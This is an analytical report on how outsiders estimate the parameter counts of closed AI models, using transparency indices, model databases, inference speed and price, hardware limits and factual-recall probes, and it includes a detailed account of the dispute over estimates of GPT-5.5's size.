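| Anthropic | Claude 4 | no | no | no |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | no | no | no |
| xAI | Grok 3 | no | no | no |
| Meta | Llama 4 | yes | yes | no |
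| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | yes | yes | no |
| DeepSeek | R1 | yes | yes | no |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | yes | yes | yes |

The last column understates what outsiders can work out. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta published the amount of training data for models whose active parameters anyone can count, and these are the only two inputs to the 6ND estimate of training compute. Meta also stated that pre-training Llama 4 took 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Wan and colleagues count this as a step back because in 2024 Meta had given the number of chips it used, but chip-hours are more useful for estimating compute.

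The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Changes in method explain some of the rise and fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and several companies responded by revealing their training compute for the first time. Fourteen companies took part that year, but only 7 of the 23 they contacted did in 2025. For the 2025 edition, the researchers also made many indicators stricter and left only 9 of the 100 unchanged.

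Cases in which a developer stopped publishing specific information are better evidence of a real decline in disclosure. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported its training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP and its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it reported neither. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and then stopped doing so.

The share of leading models with no disclosed size depends on which models are counted. In the index, 7 of 13 flagships failed the indicator that includes size. The Free Systems site has a more recent set of 28 models, mostly from 2026, of which 18 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If these companies have kept to the practice that the AI Index describes, at least 64% of the set has no disclosed size. The figure rises to 68% if it includes xAI's Grok 4.6, whose size Musk only announced. Because the site chose the models and a third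 of them are OpenAI's, the share can't be stated more precisely than about two-thirds.

### Epoch AI's model database

Researchers outside the companies collect published parameter counts in databases and estimate some of the unpublished ones. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes a database that anyone can download for free. It held 3,545 models in June 2026 and has since grown to 3,731.

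To enter Epoch AI's database, a model must have reliable documentation, include a component that learns, and have been trained. An unfinished run, such as the one the Financial Times reported at ByteDance, would probably not qualify. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets any one of several criteria, including more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users or state-of-the-art results. A model also counts as notable if its training cost at least $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is greater. Staff aim to add prominent releases within days, but others can take months. When a model comes in several sizes or versions, Epoch AI prefers to list the one that used the most compute.

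For training compute, staff enter the developer's figure if there is one and otherwise calculate it from chip-hours or from the number of operations. The documentation uses Meta's Llama 2 70B as its example:

- Meta spent 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak of about 312 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 40% of that peak, this comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.
- The model has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

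The recorded value, 8.1 × 10²³, lies between the two. Epoch AI calls Llama 2 one of the best-documented recent models, but even for this model the utilization is assumed.

Each entry has a single confidence mark covering parameters, training compute and dataset size. The mark describes the least certain of the values that staff have filled in, which is typically compute. Epoch AI now defines the levels by 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The mark works well for compute but poorly for size, because an open-weight model with an exact parameter count can get a low mark if its compute is a guess. The mark also doesn't show whether a parameter count is disclosed or estimated. A user has to check the notes on evidence and reasoning, which 45% of entries have.

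The database has a parameter count for only 64% of its models and training compute for 38%. It has the inputs for a hardware estimate even less often, with the number of chips for 23%, the training time for 15% and the standard measure of utilization for 2%. The 64% includes estimates, and most entries are far from the frontier, so it doesn't show how often developers disclose the size of frontier models. Only 138 models are labeled "frontier", which the documentation defines on one page as the top five models by training compute at the time of release and on another as the top ten.

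### Alan Thompson's models table

The independent analyst Alan D. Thompson keeps a table of more than 800 models and is much more willing to estimate the size of closed ones. Thompson (2026) prints disclosed figures in regular type and his own estimates in italics. An estimate of two trillion parameters means roughly one to three trillion. The free table omits his confidence grades, which are available only to paying subscribers.

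Thompson describes five kinds of evidence. He gives the price per token limited weight because profit margins vary so much between companies. He treats a jump in benchmark scores as a sign that size and training compute have both gone up. The chips available for training and for serving users, and the likely demand, limit what is plausible. He compares the result with open-weight models of similar ability. Finally, he uses news reports, rumours and private conversations with people at several laboratories, and says that some of these conversations directly shape entries in the table. He estimates training data mainly from the parameter count and a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, so an error in the parameter count carries over into the token count.

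Thompson's main evidence that his method works is xAI's Grok. He had estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had three trillion parameters each. On 15 November 2025, Musk said that both were based on a three-trillion-parameter model and that Grok 5 would have six trillion, a figure that also appears in his April 2026 list. This supports the method less than it seems to. Thompson cites xAI's statements that Grok 4 was a further-trained version of Grok 3, so the two matches count as one correct estimate. Musk's figure is also only an announced size. And an analyst with private sources can be right even if the other four kinds of evidence contributed little.

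Thompson seems to confuse two models in his second check. He writes that Erdil independently estimated the same 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's o1, but Erdil's estimate was for GPT-4o, as was the warning about a factor of two that Thompson quotes with it.

For open-weight models, the table is a convenient reference. It lists DeepSeek V4 Pro with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, for which 6ND gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 116.8 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters. Google publishes the sizes of its Gemma models too, so the two companies evidently don't object to publishing sizes in general, but they withhold them for their flagship models.

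The two databases emphasize different facts about Grok 4, a closed model. Thompson's methodology page lists its total size, three trillion parameters, but leaves active parameters and training tokens blank. Epoch AI highlights its training compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (presumably an estimate), and calls the training run the largest known. For the previous model, Grok 3, xAI earned only one point on compute in the transparency index, for naming the provider.

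The figures for Grok 4 are hard to reconcile. If it had the same ratio of total to active parameters as Kimi K3, it would use about 111 billion parameters per token, and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute would correspond to 750 trillion tokens, 25 times as many as Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1. Perhaps Grok 4 uses a much larger share of its parameters, reinforcement learning took an enormous amount of compute, or one of the figures is wrong. It would be much easier to tell which if xAI published the number of active parameters.

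### The arguments over publishing size

Companies mostly defend secrecy on commercial grounds. In the transparency index, Anthropic says for 27 of the 100 indicators that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google argues in more detail against publishing compute. It says that FLOP and parameter figures, combined with a description of the architecture and a summary of the training data, could give competitors an idea of its approach and help attackers reverse-engineer the model.

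This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything together, but a weaker one against publishing only the total parameter count, which reveals neither the training compute nor the cost of an answer. The active parameter count is more sensitive, since a competitor could compare it with the price per token to roughly estimate the profit margin. Token counts also raise a legal concern. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from saying anything about their training data.

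IBM met every indicator on data and compute, so disclosure is possible. IBM and Writer are the only companies in the index that disclosed their training compute. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run, and Writer put its own cost at $7–8 million. A company that has spent far more on a single run has more to lose by revealing how it did so, and Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute.

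Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* argues that secrecy makes it harder for academics to rely on commercial models and for policymakers to design meaningful rules for them. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that comparing closed models can support reliable conclusions only in principle, and that explaining why one model does better than another is harder still. Research on scaling seeks explanations of this kind, and nobody can test whether a model's size explains its results without knowing the size.

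Their argument also implies that a published parameter count wouldn't be enough to compare models. A closed model reaches users as part of a larger product, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or several models, so researchers can't tell how much of the performance comes from the model itself. The product can also change under the same name. Michaelov and colleagues cite tests in which the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognizing prime numbers shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. For a useful comparison, the count would have to belong to a fixed version that researchers could run without the rest of the product. Open weights make this possible if researchers have the hardware to run the model.

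## Estimating size from price, speed and hardware

Outsiders can observe how fast a closed model generates text and what the company charges per token, both of which depend on the model's size. Sometimes they also know roughly how many chips the developer has. This information narrows the range of possible sizes, though usually by less than published estimates suggest.

### How size limits speed

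A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the active parameters from memory. They can't do this faster than the memory's bandwidth allows, which is the number of bytes a chip can read per second. For a single user, this gives a simple limit:

tokens per second ≤ (chips × bandwidth per chip) ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Meta's Llama 3 70B is dense, so at one byte per parameter the chips read 70 gigabytes for every token. An Nvidia H100 chip reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second and a server with eight of them reads at most 26.4 terabytes, which limits the speed to about 377 tokens a second. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) cites about 150 tokens a second as the highest speed any host reached for this model on Nvidia chips in 2024.

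Communication between chips explains much of the gap. The chips split each matrix multiplication and have to combine their results several times per layer. Adding chips reduces the time spent reading the model's weights from memory but increases the time spent on communication. By Erdil's calculation, Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 24 H100s, at 152 tokens a second, and more chips would slow it down.

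The same limit can be used to estimate a model's maximum size from its speed. If an unknown model writes 100 tokens a second on the eight-chip server, the chips can read at most 264 gigabytes per token. The model has at most 132 billion active parameters at two bytes each, 264 billion at one byte or 528 billion at half a byte. With 24 chips, all three limits triple. Outsiders usually know neither the number of chips nor the number of bytes per parameter, so the upper limit could be from 132 billion to about 1.6 trillion active parameters.

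The formula also leaves out other users. A server normally handles many requests as a batch, reading the parameters once and applying them to every request. Batching doesn't slow generation until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, which happens at about 300 requests on an H100. Erdil assumes a price of $2 an hour per H100, so the server costs $16 an hour. At the ideal speed of 377 tokens a second, a million tokens would cost about $12 with one user and 4 cents with 300. Real services don't get down to 4 cents, partly because the chips must also read stored data for each conversation. But the cost of a token still depends on how busy the service is as well as on the model.

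### Epoch AI's estimates of 2024 and 2025

Comparing an unknown model with one whose size is better known removes some of these uncertainties. Erdil's 2024 estimates of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from such a comparison, with GPT-4 as the reference. The evidence on speed and price was:

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
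|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil then calculated what it would cost to serve GPT-4, and scaled-down copies of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. A copy about an eighth of the size could run at GPT-4o's speed and price and leave a reasonable profit. A very well optimized service could perhaps have run a model as large as GPT-4 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's speed and price, but without any profit. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged a considerable margin and therefore estimated a much smaller size for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another clue to its size was that it barely slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context.

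The scaled-down copies have the same proportions as GPT-4. If GPT-4o uses a smaller share of active parameters, it could have more than 200 billion parameters in total and still run at that speed.

Erdil's 2025 paper contains a fuller model of inference costs that also covers delays between chips, long contexts and mixtures of experts. Epoch AI summarizes its rule of thumb for dense models as speed falling roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. The rule fits Google's PaLM models well. Their best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and applying the rule to the smallest model's time gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

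Applying the rule to OpenAI's models gives a rough check on the 2024 estimate. GPT-4o generated text 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, so by this rule it would be 3.3 to 7.4 times smaller. If GPT-4 Turbo was as large as GPT-4, GPT-4o would have between 240 and 540 billion parameters. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion is a little below that range, but the rule is for dense models and uses speed alone. Using the rule to estimate size from speed also squares any error, so a service that runs 40% faster for an unrelated reason makes the model look half its real size.

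### Active and total parameters

Speed and price are better evidence of active parameters than of total parameters. The 2025 paper calculates how a host would serve several open-weight models on H100s if customers were willing to pay extra for speed. Three of them make a useful comparison:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
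| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 670 billion | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 |

If outsiders mistook DeepSeek-V3 for a dense model, they would infer about 60 billion parameters from its speed and perhaps 330 billion from its cost, both far below the true total.

The cost is higher than the active parameter count alone would imply because different users need different experts. If 200 users' tokens independently choose 8 of 512 experts, as in Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, together they need about 96% of the experts, and the chips read roughly 920 billion parameters per step instead of 35 billion. But all 200 users share that reading. Erdil also finds that a host can spread experts over many more chips with little extra communication, which keeps the speed up. A large total parameter count therefore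 mainly means the service needs more chips and more users, and outsiders can't see how many it has of either.

The price of input tokens depends even more on the number of active parameters. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, so the chips spend most of their time on arithmetic, and a token requires no arithmetic from the experts it doesn't use.

### Why the same model can look larger or smaller

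A host can make a model faster without changing its size. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. The large model accepts or rejects each token by a rule that keeps the probabilities of the final text the same as if it had written everything itself. In Erdil's calculations, this raises Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at about 12% higher cost. Users who applied the square-root rule to the higher speed would estimate the model's size at about 100 billion parameters.

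Precision has a similar effect, because bandwidth limits how many bytes can be moved per second. Going from 16 to 8 bits per parameter doubles the maximum speed that bandwidth allows, although communication delays make the real gain smaller. Hosts can also choose how much speed to offer. DeepSeek-V3 could run at 215 tokens a second instead of 116 if the host ignored cost and served one request at a time. Erdil leaves the chip company Groq out of the comparison with real services because it uses its own chips with a different kind of memory. Some researchers combine response times with a model's output probabilities, which requires querying the model systematically.

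The largest unknown in estimating size from price is the profit margin. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists output prices per million tokens in July 2026, including $6 for Grok 4.5, $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Mythos 5. If price were proportional to size, Grok 4.5's announced 1.5 trillion parameters would imply 12.5 trillion for Mythos 5, about 50% more than the eight trillion in the "industry estimates". But PitchBook attributes the high prices to a "reliability premium", which a company can charge for a model of any size.

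### Sizes inferred from prices alone

A newer attempt uses only the prices that developers pay to build closed models into their own software, called API prices. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, took data on about 276 models from the website LLM Stats in April 2026. For models with known sizes, they compared the parameter count with the price of input tokens. The correlation was 0.45, and a power-law curve explained 46% of the variation. When they treated each year separately, the correlation rose from 0.38 in 2024 to 0.80 in 2026, which they see as a sign that prices now follow size more closely. They then used the curves for each year to estimate the sizes of closed models:

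| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.2–12 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5–38 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14–150 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10–530 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 145,000 trillion | 20,000–1,000,000 trillion |

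Premoli and colleagues call the last result likely inaccurate and suggest that very high prices include a premium unrelated to size. The other results, which they present as plausible orders of magnitude, also have serious problems. GPT-5.2 is cheaper than GPT-5.4 but is estimated to be more than six times as large, because it was released in December 2025 and falls on a different curve. The estimated size grows with the cube of the price on the 2025 curve and with the square on the 2026 curve. A model that costs $2.50 would be estimated at 11 trillion parameters if it came out in January 2026 and about 220 trillion if it came out in December 2025.

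The steep curves also magnify differences in margin. Doubling the price of an unchanged model would quadruple its estimated size on the 2026 curve. Any host can serve an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price fairly close to cost, while only the developer and its partners sell a closed one. A curve fitted mostly to open-weight models will therefore overestimate the size of closed models, because their margins are higher. Open-weight models didn't pass 1.8 trillion parameters until July 2026, so nearly all of these estimates are extrapolations well beyond the known sizes and deserve very little weight, even as orders of magnitude.

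A calculation from hardware costs is safer but gives only a loose upper limit. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 70% of its 8-bit peak, $5 covers processing a million input tokens on a model with up to 6.3 trillion active parameters. If Opus 4.6 were that large and ran on such chips, Anthropic would just break even on its input tokens. The real active count is presumably far lower, but we can't work out how much lower from the price.

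### Fitting ten trillion parameters into memory

The memory needed for serving depends on the total count instead. Ten trillion parameters take up 20 terabytes at 16 bits each, 10 at 8 bits and 5 at 4 bits. This table compares those sizes with the memory of racks that connect 72 chips, using specifications from Nvidia for the GB200, Nvidia for the GB300, Nvidia for the Vera Rubin and AMD for the Helios:

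| Rack | Memory | Bandwidth | Share filled at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | doesn't fit | 75% | 37% |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 20 TB | 576 TB/s | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 97% | 48% | 24% |
| AMD Helios | 31 TB | 1,670 TB/s | 65% | 32% | 16% |

In an article for the newsletter Forward Future, the Nvidia investor Ben Pouladian argues that one rack stops being enough at ten trillion parameters. He thinks the first suitable system will be Nvidia's planned NVL576, with about 147 terabytes of memory. At 8 or 4 bits each, the parameters alone fit easily in one rack, so his argument depends on what else the memory must hold. For each conversation, the chips store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Pouladian expects these results to take up hundreds of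 gigabytes per session in a model of this size with a very long context.

If each session needs 200 gigabytes of memory, a GB300 rack holding the model at 8 bits would have room for about 50 sessions. The service could still run, but each token would be expensive because few users would share each read of the parameters. Shorter conversations need less memory, as do models that use linear attention in most layers, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. One current rack is therefore enough to run such a model, and Pouladian's case for larger systems is about cost and long contexts.

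An ordinary response speed doesn't rule out ten trillion parameters either. If a large batch uses nearly every expert, the GB300 rack has to read about 10 terabytes per step at 8 bits per parameter, which takes 17 milliseconds and allows at most 58 steps a second. A Vera Rubin rack could do up to 140. Using 4 bits would double both limits, and speculative decoding can produce several tokens per step. Communication delays would reduce these speeds, but a host could also use more than one rack.

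The estimate of 46 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 looks less plausible on this measure. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 23 terabytes, more than any of the Nvidia racks in the table can hold. Anthropic could split the model across racks, so this does not disprove the estimate.

### What a cluster can reveal

Multiplying a developer's chip count by peak speed per chip, utilization and running time gives a ceiling on its training compute. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is a good test because its real training compute is known fairly well. Suppose outsiders knew only that Microsoft had used 8,192 GB200 chips. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* gives no training time, so they might assume 90 days at 40% of each chip's 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The ceiling would be 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Pre-training actually ran for about 21 days at 20% of the peak and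 used 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ceiling is more than nine times the compute used.

The estimate could easily come out higher still if it used a higher peak speed for the chip. Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 rack imply 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip in 16-bit arithmetic, twice the peak that Microsoft used. The higher figure probably assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half the multiplications. Training doesn't normally use this mode.

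Getting from compute to size requires the 6ND rule, which fixes only the product of active parameters and training tokens. All of these combinations use the full 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Total parameters if 1 in 28 is active |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 300 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 106 billion | 100 trillion | 3 trillion |
| 354 billion | 30 trillion | 10 trillion |
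| 708 billion | 15 trillion | 20 trillion |

The third row has the same number of tokens and the same proportion of active parameters as MAI-Thinking-1. Outsiders could therefore have correctly concluded that the cluster was large enough to train a ten-trillion-parameter model, but Microsoft used it for a model with one trillion. The total parameter count could also vary within each row, since a dense model with 354 billion parameters would need the same compute as the mixture of experts with ten trillion.

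Ceilings are more useful for ruling out claims. On its Vera Rubin product page, Nvidia projects how many chips it would take to train a ten-trillion-parameter mixture of experts on 100 trillion tokens in one month. If 1 in 28 parameters were active, the run would require 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 83,000 GB200 chips running at 40% of their 16-bit peak for the month. Microsoft's 8,192 chips would complete only 30% of the run in 90 days. If a developer with a cluster of that size claimed to have finished such a run in three months, outsiders could reject the claim without knowing anything else about the model.

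For the companies with the most chips, the ceiling is too high to rule out many model sizes. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the Memphis site had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s in August 2026. Epoch AI bases its timeline on satellite and drone images, the cooling equipment and company disclosures. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 550,000 deployed GB200 and GB300 chips, which would be equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Even with the lower figure, the whole site could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. The ten-trillion-parameter run in the table would take less than 2% of that.

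Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use the site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that it is generally difficult to attribute chips to a company. Google DeepMind's frontier research is hard to separate from its work for Google's other products. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and it is debatable whether those chips should count towards the developer's total. Chips that are answering users' questions aren't available for training, so the largest possible training run can be far smaller than the company's chip count would imply.

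## Estimating size by questioning the model

Price and speed depend on both the model and how a company runs it. A model's answers depend much less on the hardware, so researchers have also tried to estimate size from what a model can recall. Related work uses the probabilities behind the answers, rather than their content, to work out the model's internal dimensions.

### Why recall might reveal size

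A model cannot work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so if it gives the right year, it has either stored it or guessed. If a parameter can hold only a limited amount of information, a model that recalls more such facts should need more parameters, and its recall should set a minimum for its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) turned this argument into a test that anyone with ordinary access to a model can run, although the argument's premises hold up only partly.

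Obscure facts seem hard to compress. Nearly all institutions were founded between 1500 and 2025, but specifying the year still takes about 9 bits of information. If better training methods could squeeze facts into fewer parameters, newer models would recall more than older ones of the same size. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that recall at equal size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of equal size gained about two points a month. Two outside researchers who reran an earlier version of Li's analysis also found no improvement in recall over time, even after controlling for developer and model family.

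Li tested 30 models with and without step-by-step reasoning, which raised the score in 18 cases and by 2.3 points on average. For DeepSeek V4 Pro the gain was 17.3 points. The benefit disappears on the hardest questions, which suggests that reasoning helps a model retrieve stored facts rather than derive new ones. The score therefore partly reflects how well a model retrieves facts, which may be unrelated to its size.

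The number of parameters limits how much a model can store, but only loosely. Li cites experiments that put the limit at about 2 bits per parameter, or 3.6 by another method, and a parameter kept in 8 bits could in principle hold up to 8. The limit cannot be used to calculate a model's size directly, because the test questions are a tiny sample of the facts a model may have stored, and nobody knows how many more there are. At 9 bits per answer, the 1,400 questions in Li's test require about 12,600 bits, which would fit into 6,300 parameters at 2 bits each. Li therefore has to compare the model's score with those of models of known size.

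Recall depends on the training data too. Microsoft's training run for MAI-Thinking-1 covered only about half of the general web text it had available, and the model couldn't recall a fact that appeared only in the other half, however many parameters it had. Facts that appear rarely are also hard to learn. Li asked models about 345 computer scientists and found that their citation counts and h-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has) explained only about 35% of the variation in how often models recognized them. Models recognized researchers associated with a software tool that was very popular or had its own Wikipedia page at least 86% of the time, however few citations the researchers had. Li concludes that recognition depends on how often the specific fact appears in the training text. A large model trained mostly on code and synthetic data could easily do badly on a recall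 test.

A model can also score too high for its size. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B does as well as Li would expect from a model with 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size. The test's estimates can therefore be too high or too low, even though the argument behind them is about a minimum.

### The questions and the fitted line

Li's 1,400 questions are split into seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401, mostly the easy ones because it couldn't reliably write questions beyond its own knowledge. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a free database of facts. A further 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from earlier versions.

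Six reference models determine the tiers. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that can answer it:

| Tier | Smallest reference model that answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
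| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unknown) | Research field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt |
| 7 | None | Country in which the mountain Tadekho Hill lies |

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores. In the revised version of the paper, from July 2026, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

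score in % ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the formula for size. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so the logarithm is (82.6 − 24.2) ÷ 15.9, or about 3.67, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters. GPT-5.4 scored 72.3%, which corresponds to 1.1 trillion. The lead of 10.3 points implies that GPT-5.5 is 10^(10.3 ÷ 15.9), or about 4.4, times as large. An error of one point in the score changes the estimated size by about 16%.

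To check the line, Li left out each open-weight model in turn, refitted the line to the others and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. Li's 90% intervals extend a factor of 3.2 in each direction. These figures are probably too favourable for closed models, because Li first excluded open-weight models that refused unusually often or that post-training had damaged, and no one can screen closed models this way without knowing their size.

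In mixture-of-experts models, the score follows total parameters more closely than active ones. Total parameters explain 67% of the variation between these models and active parameters 41%. The researchers who reran the earlier version thought this gap somewhat misleading, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to explain much. They found that the typical error in estimated size was only about 13% worse with active parameters. Still, a model's factual knowledge is more useful than its speed or price for estimating the total, if only because those depend so heavily on the active count.

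### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread quickly on social media. The estimate is very close to the ten trillion in the rumours and announcements about other models, but it failed the first outside check.

That version subtracted a point for every wrong answer, to discourage guessing. According to the paper, a model's score in a tier could fall below zero, but the two researchers who reran the code found that it replaced negative tier scores with zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot on hard questions. For example, a model that gets 5% of a tier right and 80% wrong should score −75% there, but the code gave it zero. Higher scores for small models make the fitted line flatter, so the same lead in score implies a larger lead in size. In Li's later comparison of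 the two rules, a tenfold increase in size raises the score by 16.5 points with the floor at zero and 29.5 points without it. A 10-point lead implies 4 times the size with the floor and 2.2 times without it.

The two researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about researchers who share a name with someone else. Another was about the highest peak in Bangladesh, where new surveys had changed the accepted answer. With these questions and the floor removed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, fell from 3.1 trillion in the original version to 680 billion.

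They didn't claim that 1.5 trillion was the right answer. Without the floor, the line explained 82% of the variation among open-weight models, down from 92%, so the original scoring was better judged by fit alone. They thought the basic idea was sound but presented their result as evidence that the method's estimates are too sensitive to scoring choices.

In a reply, Li largely agreed, accepting that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days without outside review. Li also listed estimates for GPT-5.5 under different combinations of scoring rule and calibration models, none of them obviously unreasonable. The estimates ranged from 1.9 trillion parameters, with the original penalty and no floor, to 10.4 trillion, with no penalty and only mixture-of-experts models in the calibration.

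The revised paper drops the penalty. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, so no tier score can be negative and the floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Li chose this rule because it has no settings that anyone could tune to get a desired answer. That is a good principle, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. The other rules in the revised paper put GPT-5.5 at anywhere from 0.97 to 4.9 trillion parameters, and Li's earlier reply gave 7.6 trillion for scoring without a penalty. According to the revised paper, removing the ambiguous questions changes individual frontier estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop from 7.6 to 4.7 trillion must come from other differences between the versions. The revision still has inconsistencies, such as describing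 89 calibration models in its abstract and introduction but using 93 in later sections. An AI coding agent again did the coding, experiments and writing, under Li's direction.

The 4.7 trillion estimate is therefore best read as "probably more than one trillion". Its interval covers only the scatter of open-weight models around one fitted line, and the dispute showed that the choice of line matters about as much as that scatter.

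### What refusals do to the estimates

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 61.9%, which the line converts to 236 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of 74 to 753 billion. Without step-by-step reasoning, the same method gives 892 billion for Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 and 538 billion for Opus 4.7. Li doesn't think Anthropic's flagship shrank by more than 80% in two releases. The later models refuse to answer much more often, and the test scores a refusal as a lack of knowledge. The questions about computer scientists also tell the model to say if it doesn't recognize the person, which makes a cautious model more likely to refuse.

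Anthropic's Sonnet models show how large the effect can be. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85%. The overall score fell from 72.6% to 51.1%, which would make Sonnet 4 more than 20 times smaller than 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic much more likely trained Sonnet 4 to be more cautious, although the test can't show how many of the refused questions it could have answered. Li treats the estimates for models like these as lower bounds.

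Penalizing wrong answers partly corrects for this but introduces another bias. Under the harshest penalty Li tried, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters. The estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion, so Opus 4.7 appears to be the larger model.

A few closed models have a size from another source that can serve as a rough check:

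- Li estimates 2 trillion parameters for Grok 4, which has 3 trillion according to Musk.
- The estimate for Qwen3-Max is about 600 billion, and Alibaba Cloud says the model has over a trillion.
- GPT-4's score of 68.6% corresponds to about 620 billion on Li's line, a third of the reported 1.8 trillion.

All three estimates are too low, though the sizes used for comparison fall within the 90% intervals. The test may generally underestimate closed models, in which case GPT-5.5 would have more than 4.7 trillion parameters. But there are only three cases, and the sizes used for comparison are only announced or reported.

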